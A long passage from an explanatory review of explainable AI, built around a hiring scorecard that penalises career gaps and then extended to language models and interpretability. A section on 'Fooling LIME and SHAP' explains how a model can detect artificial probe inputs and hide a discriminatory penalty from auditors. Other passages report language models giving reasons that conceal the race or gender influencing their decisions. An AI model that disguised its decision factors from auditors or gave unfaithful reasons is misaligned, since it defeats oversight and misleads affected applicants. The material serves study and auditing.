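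In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend these results to other forms of explanation. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out some way the model might treat other cases that the decision alone left open. They prove that if the model can be arbitrarily complex, SHAP, ordinary counterfactuals and rules with exceptions are all uninformative, no matter how many explanations are collected. The same explanations become informative if there is a known limit on the model's complexity, such as a maximum number of successive questions in a decision tree.

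For example, our applicant learns from her counterfactual that she would have scored 65 without the gap. If she knows that the company uses a single weighted sum, she can infer that a gap lowers everyone's score by 15 points. But with no knowledge of the model, she learns only how it would score one hypothetical applicant, who matches her except for the gap.

Two kinds of explanation are informative however complex the model is. The first is a rule without exceptions, like the one about six years and a gap, which gives the result for everyone it covers. The second is a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because anyone closer to her than that counterfactual must have received the same decision she did. Most programs find a close counterfactual but cannot guarantee that it is the closest.

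Under this strict definition, an explanation that makes some pattern very likely but not certain counts as uninformative. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version for later work and accept that explanations can still help developers find faults. Their results suggest that whoever sends an explanation to people affected by a decision should also tell them how simple the model is, which would take little effort.

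### Comparing her with other people

The company could also show the applicant how it treated similar people in the past. It might tell her that, under the original formula, a man with six years of experience, a mark of 72 and no gap scored 65.6 and got an interview, while a woman with seven years, a mark of 68 and a gap scored 53.4 and did not get one.

Explanations of this kind are easy to follow, and these two cases would immediately show her the gap. They also provide information that a stated reason does not. In an example from *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a person whose application failed because of "insufficient credit history" knows the reason but can't check whether the assessment was accurate or whether similar applicants got the same treatment.

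How much she learns depends on which cases the company picks. The program needs a measure of similarity, and if that measure gives the gap a lot of weight, the most similar people will also have gaps. Most of them will have failed too, so she will learn nothing about the gap. Showing her real people's records also raises privacy questions.

Concept-based explanations try to describe a model in terms that people use, such as "stripes" in a picture or "family care" in a CV. They are designed mainly for neural networks, whose inputs may be thousands of pixels or words that mean little individually. Using TCAV, one such method, a developer would collect some CVs that mention time off for family care and some that do not. She would run both sets through the network, record its internal activity and find the direction in which that activity differs between the two sets. She could then test whether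 shifting the activity slightly in that direction lowers the score.

The company's scorecard has no such inner activity to examine. It records only whether there was a gap, so it can't treat family care differently from prison or a trip round the world. If the company used a network that read whole CVs, TCAV might show that family care itself lowered the score. But somebody would have to think of testing for it, and the direction TCAV used to represent family care might partly reflect something that often goes with it, such as part-time work. If the developer labelled the same direction "lack of commitment", a recruiter might think the low score was deserved.

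### What the gaps were for

Most of the gaps among these applicants come from caring for children, and people with gaps do the job just as well as people without them. The company is therefore penalising people mainly for looking after their children, without getting better project managers as a result.

Neither fact is in the formula. Someone could memorise the scorecard and predict every score correctly without learning why people had gaps or how they performed at work. SHAP, LIME and the counterfactuals can't supply the missing facts either, since they work only from the model and its inputs. More faithful explanations would not help, because the explanations of the original scorecard are already accurate.

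Comparing outcomes by group can reveal part of what is missing. Imagine 1,000 applicants, half of them women. Of the 200 with gaps, 160 are women, and 150 of the gaps come from caring for children. Suppose that 40 per cent of applicants without a gap get an interview, but only 10 per cent of those with one, whatever the reason for it. The results would then be as follows:

| Group | Applicants | Interviews | Rate |
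|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 152 | 30.4% |
| Men | 500 | 188 | 37.6% |
| Took time out to care for children | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Everybody else | 850 | 325 | 38.2% |

An auditor who compared women with men would find that the women's rate was 81 per cent of the men's. This just passes a US rule of thumb that treats anything below 80 per cent as a warning sign. An auditor who compared carers with everybody else would find that the carers' rate was about a quarter of the others'. The auditor could make this second comparison only if somebody had recorded why people had gaps.

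Carers might also have had less experience or lower marks, so the group figures are much more useful together with the scorecard, which shows how a gap lowers the score. The figures then show whom this disadvantages.

To find out whether gaps predict performance, the company would need records of how people did after it hired them. Simply comparing employees with and without gaps could mislead it, because applicants with gaps need more experience to get an interview. With a mark of 70, for example, they need 8.5 years, while applicants without gaps need only 4.75. The company would therefore partly be measuring the effect of experience. It should compare people with similar experience and marks, but it may not have hired enough people with gaps to do so.

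Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, offers a way to see where such facts belong. Using the example of Nora, a competent candidate whom an algorithm rejects, Kasirzadeh arranges explanations in a hierarchy with five levels:

- Structural explanations describe how somebody turned a situation into numbers.
- Statistical and optimality explanations describe what the training procedure tried to achieve and what it assumed.
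- Correlational explanations describe which inputs go together with which results.
- Causal explanations describe which inputs produced the result.
- Example-based explanations compare the case with others, real or imagined, and include counterfactuals.

Most of the explanations our applicant could receive belong to the last three levels, but some of the most important questions about her case belong to the first two. A structural explanation would show that the company had recorded every career break as just a yes or a no. A statistical one might show where the 15 points came from. In Nora's case, the company might define a good employee as one who stays a long time, because replacing staff is expensive. If our company had trained its model to predict length of stay, the model could penalise gaps even though they have nothing to do with how well people work.

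Kasirzadeh warns that if companies only have to give explanations that lay people can easily understand, they may be able to hide the main reason for a decision. "You would have got an interview with 8.5 years of experience" could be such an explanation. But even explanations at all five levels might leave out the childcare, which is a fact about the applicants' lives, not the algorithm. Kasirzadeh says people also judge explanations against their own background assumptions, and here a recruiter would need background knowledge as well.

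The same facts affect what the applicant could achieve with a complaint. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors show at most that a model makes a mistake somewhere near a person. Our applicant might argue that the company should treat her the same as a nearly identical person without a gap, who would have got an interview. Even if she is right, it follows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and the company could answer that it should have rejected them both.

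They propose three kinds of evidence that would strengthen her case. She might show that the company's information is wrong, for instance if it recorded a part-time job as a gap. She might have further evidence that outweighs the score, such as a reference from a similar project. Or she might show that models as well supported as the company's produce different decisions about her. If 40 out of 100 equally good models would have selected her for an interview, then at least 40 of them are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct.

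The last kind of evidence helps her case. Gaps don't predict performance, so a formula without the penalty should be at least as accurate, and that formula gives her 65. But Freiesleben and colleagues hold a company only to its own standards. If gaps did predict performance slightly, the penalty might meet those standards and still be unfair to parents. She would then need a moral argument, which none of this evidence can replace.

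The table sets out what each form contributes in her case.

| Form | Question answered | Moral factor shown | What must be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | How does the company calculate any score? | Every gap costs 15 points, whatever the reason | Why people had gaps, and whether gaps predict performance |
| Shapley values | Why is her score below average? | The gap is what pulls her below average | Who is in the average, what a change would do, and both facts about gaps |
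| LIME | Which weights fit applicants close to her? | A gap costs people like her 15 points | Where the explanation stops being true, and both facts about gaps |
| Counterfactual | What would have got her an interview? | She would have passed without the gap | The counterfactuals the company left out, and both facts about gaps |
| Rule | Which of her details settle the result? | With her gap and experience, no mark could help | Whether the rule has exceptions, and both facts about gaps |
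| Similar past cases | How did the company treat people like her? | A similar man without a gap got an interview | How the company chose the cases, and records of reasons and performance |
| Concept-based | Does a network respond to an idea such as family care? | Nothing for the scorecard; for a network, perhaps a penalty for care | Somebody to propose the right concept, and evidence about performance |
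| Comparison by group | Who gets interviews? | Carers rarely do | Records of why people had gaps, the cause of the difference, and evidence about performance |

### Explanations built to hide discrimination

So far the company has been honest, or at worst selective. A dishonest company could build software that discriminates while producing explanations that look fair.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) showed how a program can hide a penalty from both methods. They test a model on artificial cases, created by altering or mixing the details of real ones. Many of these cases look odd, like an applicant who left school three years ago and has nine years of experience, so a program can learn to recognise them. It can then take 15 points off for a gap when it scores a real application, and use a formula that ignores gaps when it scores an artificial one. LIME's output would indicate that gaps make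 no difference, although every real applicant with a gap loses the points.

In the paper's test, the model based its decisions on race alone. After the attack, race no longer appeared as important in LIME's explanations and was largely hidden in SHAP's. Developers who used these methods to look for bias could have approved the model.

Researchers have since found partial defences. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the COMPAS data and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias substantially better than either method alone. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) also repeated the attack and scored the explanations with a measure called AXE, which always rated the correct explanation above the false ones. These results against a known attack are encouraging, but a company that knew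 about the defences could try to design around them.

There may be no complete defence against misleading explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that companies can disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if auditors rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. It also reports that detecting the disguise can be extremely hard computationally. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* concludes that available detection methods cannot eliminate cherry-picking in general.

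Dishonest companies can also manipulate comparisons by group. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how a company can give auditors a sample of cases that looks fair and still resembles its real data. It calls this an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to catch them. Selective reporting takes even less effort. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how an organisation can publish the measures on which its system looks fair and suppress the others. Our company could truthfully announce that women get interviews at 81 per cent of the rate for men, without mentioning carers.

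Auditors are harder to fool if they choose the cases themselves and make them realistic. They could send the company two ordinary applications, each with six years of experience and a mark of 70, and mention a career gap in only one. If the software treated them like any other applications, the scores would be 50 and 65.

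## What language models say about their decisions, and what can be checked inside them

Suppose the company replaces its scorecard with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model reads each CV alongside the job description, writes "interview" or "reject", and adds a paragraph of reasons. Our applicant reads that her experience is solid but that other candidates have led larger projects more recently. She can ask whether her two years of caring counted against her, and whether that was fair, and she gets a fluent reply each time. This is closer to the explanations Khalili imagined for Amy and Frank than any list of weights is.

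But the model produces its reasons like all its other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Nothing in this process ensures that they describe what led to the word "reject". Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models tune software. When the models could observe little of what determined the result, their changes often worked even though their explanations of why were wrong, and these explanations were as coherent as correct ones.

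### Changing one detail

Researchers can test an explanation without understanding the network that produced it. The main test has three steps:

1. Give the model an application, and record its decision and its reasons.
2. Change one detail that might matter, such as the name, and ask again.
3. If the decision changes, check whether the reasons mention that detail.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. In its example, a model chooses the better nurse from a compassionate, highly intelligent man of 54 and a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. The answers favoured the woman by 74 per cent to 26. To test whether sex mattered, a researcher could swap the candidates' sexes and ask again.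 If the model then favoured the 54-year-old but still cited only compassion and problem-solving, its explanation would be incomplete.

Work of this kind grew rapidly in 2023. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave a stereotyped answer and justified it without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. Other researchers added a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option A, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned using it. This test can reveal an omission only when the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models follow them less often.

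*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the test closest to our applicant's case. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real CVs, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and told the models not to discriminate. The instruction worked in a simple set-up, but stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

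The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They examined the 63 CVs on which its decision changed with the name, and found no mention of either trait in its reasoning. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a few of these decisions may have changed by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups, so at least some of the explanations must have left out something that affected the decision. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study and may do better or worse.

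The reasons the models give may still have influenced the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) also examined decisions about CVs and found that sentences describing a candidate as overqualified were among those that pushed a model most strongly towards rejection. Some of these neutral-sounding sentences appeared more often for Black women than for white men, or the reverse. Across eight CVs, they accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the effect of race and gender on the decision.

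That figure comes from a regression on very few CVs and was statistically significant for only five of them. But it suggests that an explanation can be true and still conceal discrimination. The model may have rejected someone because it had described her as overqualified, and her name may have made that description more likely. A human recruiter who finds fault more readily with some people than with others can also sincerely give reasons that conceal discrimination. Nobody could detect this from a single rejection letter, so an auditor would have to compare how often "overqualified" appears for different groups.

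Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal biased decisions either. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. The correlation between the two was below 0.6, so bias in the reasoning only partly predicted bias in the answers.

### Reasons that may have made no difference

Suppose the letter tells our applicant that her CV shows no experience managing a budget. She can check whether that is true. If it is, she could add a line about managing one and see whether the decision changes.

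*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports this kind of test on small open models, which anyone can download. The "candidates" were Wikipedia entries, mostly about films and people. Each model chose one entry as the answer to a question and gave a reason for rejecting another, such as a missing date of death. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the entry contained the supposedly missing fact.

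When the fact really was missing, Rastogi inserted it and asked again. In one of three sets of tests, models switched more often to the entry they had rejected than they did when Rastogi inserted an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The other two sets showed no clear difference. This is weak evidence that the stated reasons mattered, and a company would probably use a much stronger model than the ones tested. Applicants are at least in a good position to spot false complaints about their own CVs.

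Models can also describe what would have changed their decision, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that these descriptions can mislead. The changes the models proposed would usually have reversed the decision but were far larger than necessary. A patient might learn that a blood pressure of 110 would have put her at low risk, when a much smaller drop would have been enough. Our applicant might give up on the company after reading that she needed fifteen years of experience, when nine would have done.

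### Predicting the next decision

If the reasons a model gives for its decisions are true, they should help people predict how it will treat similar cases. De Regt's criterion for understanding a theory requires much the same ability. Mayne and colleagues tested whether the reasons given by 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, help with such predictions. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. The cases included patients who might have heart disease, employees who might resign, and dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

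A second model saw the first model's decision on one case and guessed what it would decide on the other. It also made a guess with the first model's explanation in front of it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the second model is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent, depending on which model made the decisions. Every model's explanations therefore contained some information about how it decided.

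But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five models doing the guessing got the second case wrong. Explanations helped least with the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 per cent, compared with almost 43 per cent for diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, as the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

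Many people accept the principle that GPT-5.2 cited, so a reader could easily find the explanation convincing and never ask about the sex of the victims. Peters argued that people tend to act on the reasons they have given, but GPT-5.2 did not follow its stated principle even in an almost identical case.

These failures do not always involve sensitive traits. When models guessed people's incomes from 1994 census data, their explanations were more likely to mislead after changes to education or occupation, but not after changes to sex, race or age. The hiring results may differ because Karvonen and Marks told their models to ignore race and gender, whereas a model guessing someone's 1994 income would be less likely to avoid mentioning sex. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures they observed occur mostly because complicated reasoning is hard to describe, rather than because models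 try to hide bias.

### Looking inside the model

If people can't rely on the written reasons, they could examine the network that produced them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what its parts do by looking for features (patterns of activity that represent something, such as a woman's name) and circuits (chains of parts that affect one another). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how a model finds the capital of the state that contains a given city. They identified small sets of neurons, the network's basic units, that represented the step from the city to its state. Altering those neurons could change the model's answer.

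Many researchers had given up on reading individual neurons. In one image model, for example, a single neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. But the second network only approximates the first, so its account of the first may be unfaithful, as LIME's explanations can be.

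In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread such examples. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some apparently unrelated jobs have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata called his view a working hypothesis and said the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

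His colleagues at the company Goodfire followed this up in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

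In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons contribute to a model's output. They did this work in a programme run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A single fact usually depended on many neurons, but most of these represented something related to it.

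*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found Cammarata's work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models.

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, people might still be unable to follow the decision the neurons produce together. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. For each word or part of a word, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A recruiter could not read through them all, even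 if each one had a perfect label.

The labels may be wrong, too. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and say how uncertain it is.

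### From a trait inside the model to a wrong decision

Karvonen and Marks tested the influence of race and gender more directly by changing the internal activity of open models. Much as in TCAV, they found the directions in which a model's activity differed between texts about Black and white people, and between texts about men and women. Then, while the model read a CV, they shifted its activity along these directions to the midpoint between the groups. The gap in interview rates, which had reached 11 points in one of these models, fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a mention of a historically Black college.

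This is good evidence that the models used race and gender, or something closely associated with them. Finding an active "woman" neuron would be much weaker evidence, because a model has to keep track of a person's sex just to write "she". The researchers had to change the activity and see whether the decisions changed.

An auditor can usually find out whether race made a difference by changing the name on a CV, without looking inside the model. Looking inside is more useful when nobody knows which detail to change. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. A similar audit might expose a penalty that a company had concealed. But the auditor would need the model itself, and many companies only rent access to one.

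It might also show how a factor affects the score. If our applicant's gap activated neurons related to outdated skills, the recruiter could ask whether project management had changed much in two years. If it activated neurons related to a lack of commitment, he would have a strong reason to ignore the score, since he knows she was looking after a sick parent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's researchers have moved away from trying to understand whole networks and towards questions such as what drove a particular decision. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Answers to such questions would be much more useful to a recruiter than a complete map of the network.

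Knowing for certain that a model used a factor would not settle whether it should have. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. It also found that alignment, the training meant to make models behave as people want, shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired. Most people would condemn the penalty for disability. They would disagree more about the advantage for women and Black candidates, which some would consider unfair to everyone else and others would consider a reasonable correction for discrimination elsewhere. Few people would object if a model used a candidate's disability to suggest giving her extra time in a test.

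Karvonen and Marks had to decide that race and gender should not count before they removed the influence of either. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) describe interpretability as a debugging tool for people involved in moral decisions. That seems right, but interpretability, like the explanations Robbins discussed, helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable.

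### Reporting reasons and helping people reason

The company could keep its printed scorecard and give the recruiter a language model to discuss the results with, instead of having a model explain its own decision. The model might generate a question about why a gap should take 15 points off an applicant's score, a reminder that many people with gaps have been caring for someone, or a suggestion to compare the later performance of employees with and without gaps. The recruiter could check its arithmetic against the scorecard. He could also judge its arguments for himself, because the strength of an argument that penalising carers is unfair doesn't depend on what happened inside the model that produced it.

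Faithfulness matters much less in this role, though the model could still get facts wrong or leave out the best arguments on one side. Faithfulness matters a great deal when the model made the decision, because the applicant needs to know what happened in her case. The same paragraph about recent experience could be sensible advice about her CV but a false account of why the model rejected her.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations produced a gain of 35.9 per cent, and the substitutes 31.7 per cent. The difference was smaller for the other four families, though their own explanations always did slightly better. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.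 But the substitutes provided most of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the ones they were explaining. A company could therefore have one model reject our applicant and another write her letter, and the letter might seem just as informative. She should at least be able to find out whether the same model did both.

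## Experiments on understanding a system and noticing unfairness

A rejection letter can read well and contain nothing true about the model that rejected the applicant, so her opinion of the letter is poor evidence that she understands the decision. Likewise, the recruiter's opinion of an explanation is poor evidence that he understands the software. Suppose the company adds an explanation to every score on his screen. A researcher could study the effect by asking him whether he understands the software, having him predict the scores of new applicants, checking whether he now chooses better project managers, or seeing whether he notices that the software penalises carers.

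An explanation may do well on one of these tests and badly on the rest. Many experiments use another measure, how fair people think a system is. That opinion can change even when the system stays the same.

### Feeling that one understands

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it in detail. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar illusion about AI, found by Chromik and colleagues, in which people who had read seemingly clear explanations of a model felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, people become less confident in their understanding once they have to apply it. So a company could ask recruiters to predict a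 few scores before they start relying on explanations.

People can also understand more than they realise. The survey mentions a study in which explanations of an interpretable model improved people's scores on objective tests of understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood the model.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) suggests one source of false confidence. It compared four kinds of explanation and tested people on what each one stated and what it left open. People did well on the stated content of the explanations they found easiest, but badly on what those explanations left open. Our applicant could make this kind of mistake with the SHAP list, which shows that her gap lowered her score by 12 points. She would fully understand that, but might wrongly assume that a shorter gap would have lowered it less.

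Language models can make explanations much easier to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of the kind that SHAP and LIME produce, covering seven uses of AI such as credit scoring and predicting heart attacks. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol explaining it. With the text, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

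Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone had understood the charts correctly, and they accept that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding. At least some people seem likely to have agreed with the texts without understanding the charts, since participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with the extra text, a difference that could be due to chance. The texts also gave people reasons for trust that had nothing to do with understanding. For example, the text about a system for inspecting circuit boards mentioned that the system had made inspectors more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that people like such texts, but a company should not take it as evidence that the texts would help a recruiter see what is wrong with a score.

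### Predicting a system and deciding better

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used harder tests in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. One group saw only the model's predictions. A second also saw feature attributions, and a third saw ordinary counterfactuals. The fourth saw counterfactuals given as ranges instead of single values, for example, that the prediction would have been higher for a house with between 120 and 150 square metres.

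In the first part, people saw the details of a house, the model's prediction and their group's explanation, if it had one, and then estimated the true price. The group with ranges came significantly closer than the group without explanations. The other two groups were not significantly closer than the group without explanations, but the three groups with explanations did not differ significantly from one another.

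In the second part, people saw only the details of a house and had to guess what the model would predict. No group did better than any other, so this test gave no evidence that people who had worked with explanations had learned more about the model's behaviour than people who had only seen its predictions.

In the last part, people could give their own estimate or let the model decide. Those who had seen ranges chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanations. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

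Röber and colleagues treat the better estimates in the first part as a sign of better understanding. But the model's prediction was on the screen and was usually closer to the truth than people's own guesses, so they could have improved simply by copying it more. That would also explain why the same group handed over more decisions later. Copying an accurate model does no harm when estimating house prices, but a recruiter who copies a model more readily will also copy its unfairness.

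Professionals do not always benefit from explanations either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own and 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

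Similar maps helped factory inspectors more. In the study from which Truss and colleagues took their circuit board, the maps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. An inspector who sees a bright patch over a connector can check the connector for a fault. A recruiter who reads that an employment gap lowered a score can confirm that the gap exists, but he can't determine from the gap itself whether it should count.

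### A model that fails every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a discriminatory model to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which they need to practise as lawyers. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes. This rule is right 93.7 per cent of the time because nearly all the candidates in the data passed, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

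Eighty-three people each looked at eight candidates, saw the model's prediction for each and judged whether the candidate would pass. One group saw little besides the candidate's profile and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's details and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the information was correct.

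The people who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups combined. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong, and more satisfied with the explanation. In the group that saw least, 12 of the 28 people wrote that there was a problem involving race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups.

Correll and colleagues asked four questions about fairness, and only the ratings of fairness across races differed significantly between groups. The group that saw least rated the model 3.9 out of 7 on this question, while the other two groups rated it about 4.8. Nobody fully identified the rule. Three people identified part of it, for example by naming race together with family income, which the model ignored.

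Correll and colleagues deliberately withheld whatever would have revealed the rule. They left out feature attributions, which would have ranked race and gender at the top, and a statistical test that would have shown how closely the predictions followed race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates gave their actual exam results instead of the model's predictions, so a reader couldn't see that the model would have failed every Black man, including the many who passed. The charts covered every detail in the data, which encouraged people to think the model used them all.

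Nobody in the experiment received a good explanation, so it can't show that good explanations fail to expose discrimination. But it does show that a company can make a discriminatory model more convincing without lying. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than thirty people. Still, the people with the least information were the most suspicious, which counts against the view that more transparency is always better.

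### A plausible reason for a biased recommendation

In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), the software's explanations for its hiring recommendations left out gender. Participants played a hiring manager who chose between pairs of candidates using photographs and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. In the middle part of the experiment, software recommended one candidate from each pair. Whenever a man competed with a woman, it recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others, regardless of the scores.

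Half the participants also saw a counterfactual statement, for example that the software would have recommended candidate B if her education had been better. When the candidates were a man and a woman, this was false because no change in her education would have made any difference, but participants had no way of knowing that.

When the candidates were about equally qualified, people followed the software around 70 per cent of the time. Only 8 of 294 people mentioned any systematic bias. Another 51 tried to work out the software's rule, with guesses such as that it gave the most weight to education or tended to pick the candidate on the left. More people may have noticed the bias, because the only question about it was optional and asked just whether they had noticed anything about the tool. Still, many people answered it, and hardly any mentioned gender.

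Kuhl and Bush then had people choose without the software. Those who had seen only recommendations leaned towards the sex it had favoured, while those who had also seen counterfactuals leaned towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked some resistance, perhaps unconsciously. This analysis used only 130 people in four groups, so the result needs to be replicated. Even if it is, a manager who starts to favour women because software favoured men has not understood what was wrong with the software.

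### Showing people that gender counted

People react very differently when an explanation does mention a sensitive trait. Earlier studies, including Binns et al. (2018) and Dodge et al. (2019), mostly measured how fair people thought a system was. Dodge et al. hoped that explanations would also enable people "to identify and address fairness and other issues". In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested that hope by looking at what people did.

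In one experiment, 600 people decided whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, which tended to mislabel male teachers as professors and female professors as teachers. The first group saw no explanation. The second saw words related to the job, highlighted by LIME. The third saw highlighted words related to gender, because their recommendations came from a model that relied on such words.

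People who saw gendered words rated the system's fairness 2.54 out of 5 on average, while those who saw job-related words rated it 3.53. The group that saw gendered words also overrode the system more often. But neither explanation significantly changed people's accuracy, which was 59.5 per cent without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job-related words and 58.0 per cent with gendered ones.

Explanations that showed gendered words made the errors more even. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers more often than male ones, by 19.3 percentage points. Among those who saw gendered words, the gap was 9.7 points. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people had become more likely to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one, and made more mistakes about male professors. The errors had shifted, but people had not become better at spotting them. Similarly, a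 recruiter who learned about the penalty for carers might put every carer back on his list, including those who lacked the experience the job requires.

The explanations showing job-related words are at least as worrying. They accurately described a model that relied on those words, but they reassured people about recommendations that still disadvantaged women, and the gap in errors even grew. Someone who checks only whether an explanation mentions gender will approve such a model.

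### Believing that a difference is justified

People's sense of fairness also depends on what they think causes a difference between groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about software that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88 per cent of the time, and one trained only on Race B 78 per cent. People then rated three versions of a combined system. The first was right 88 per cent of the time for both races, the second 83 per cent for both, and the third kept the difference.

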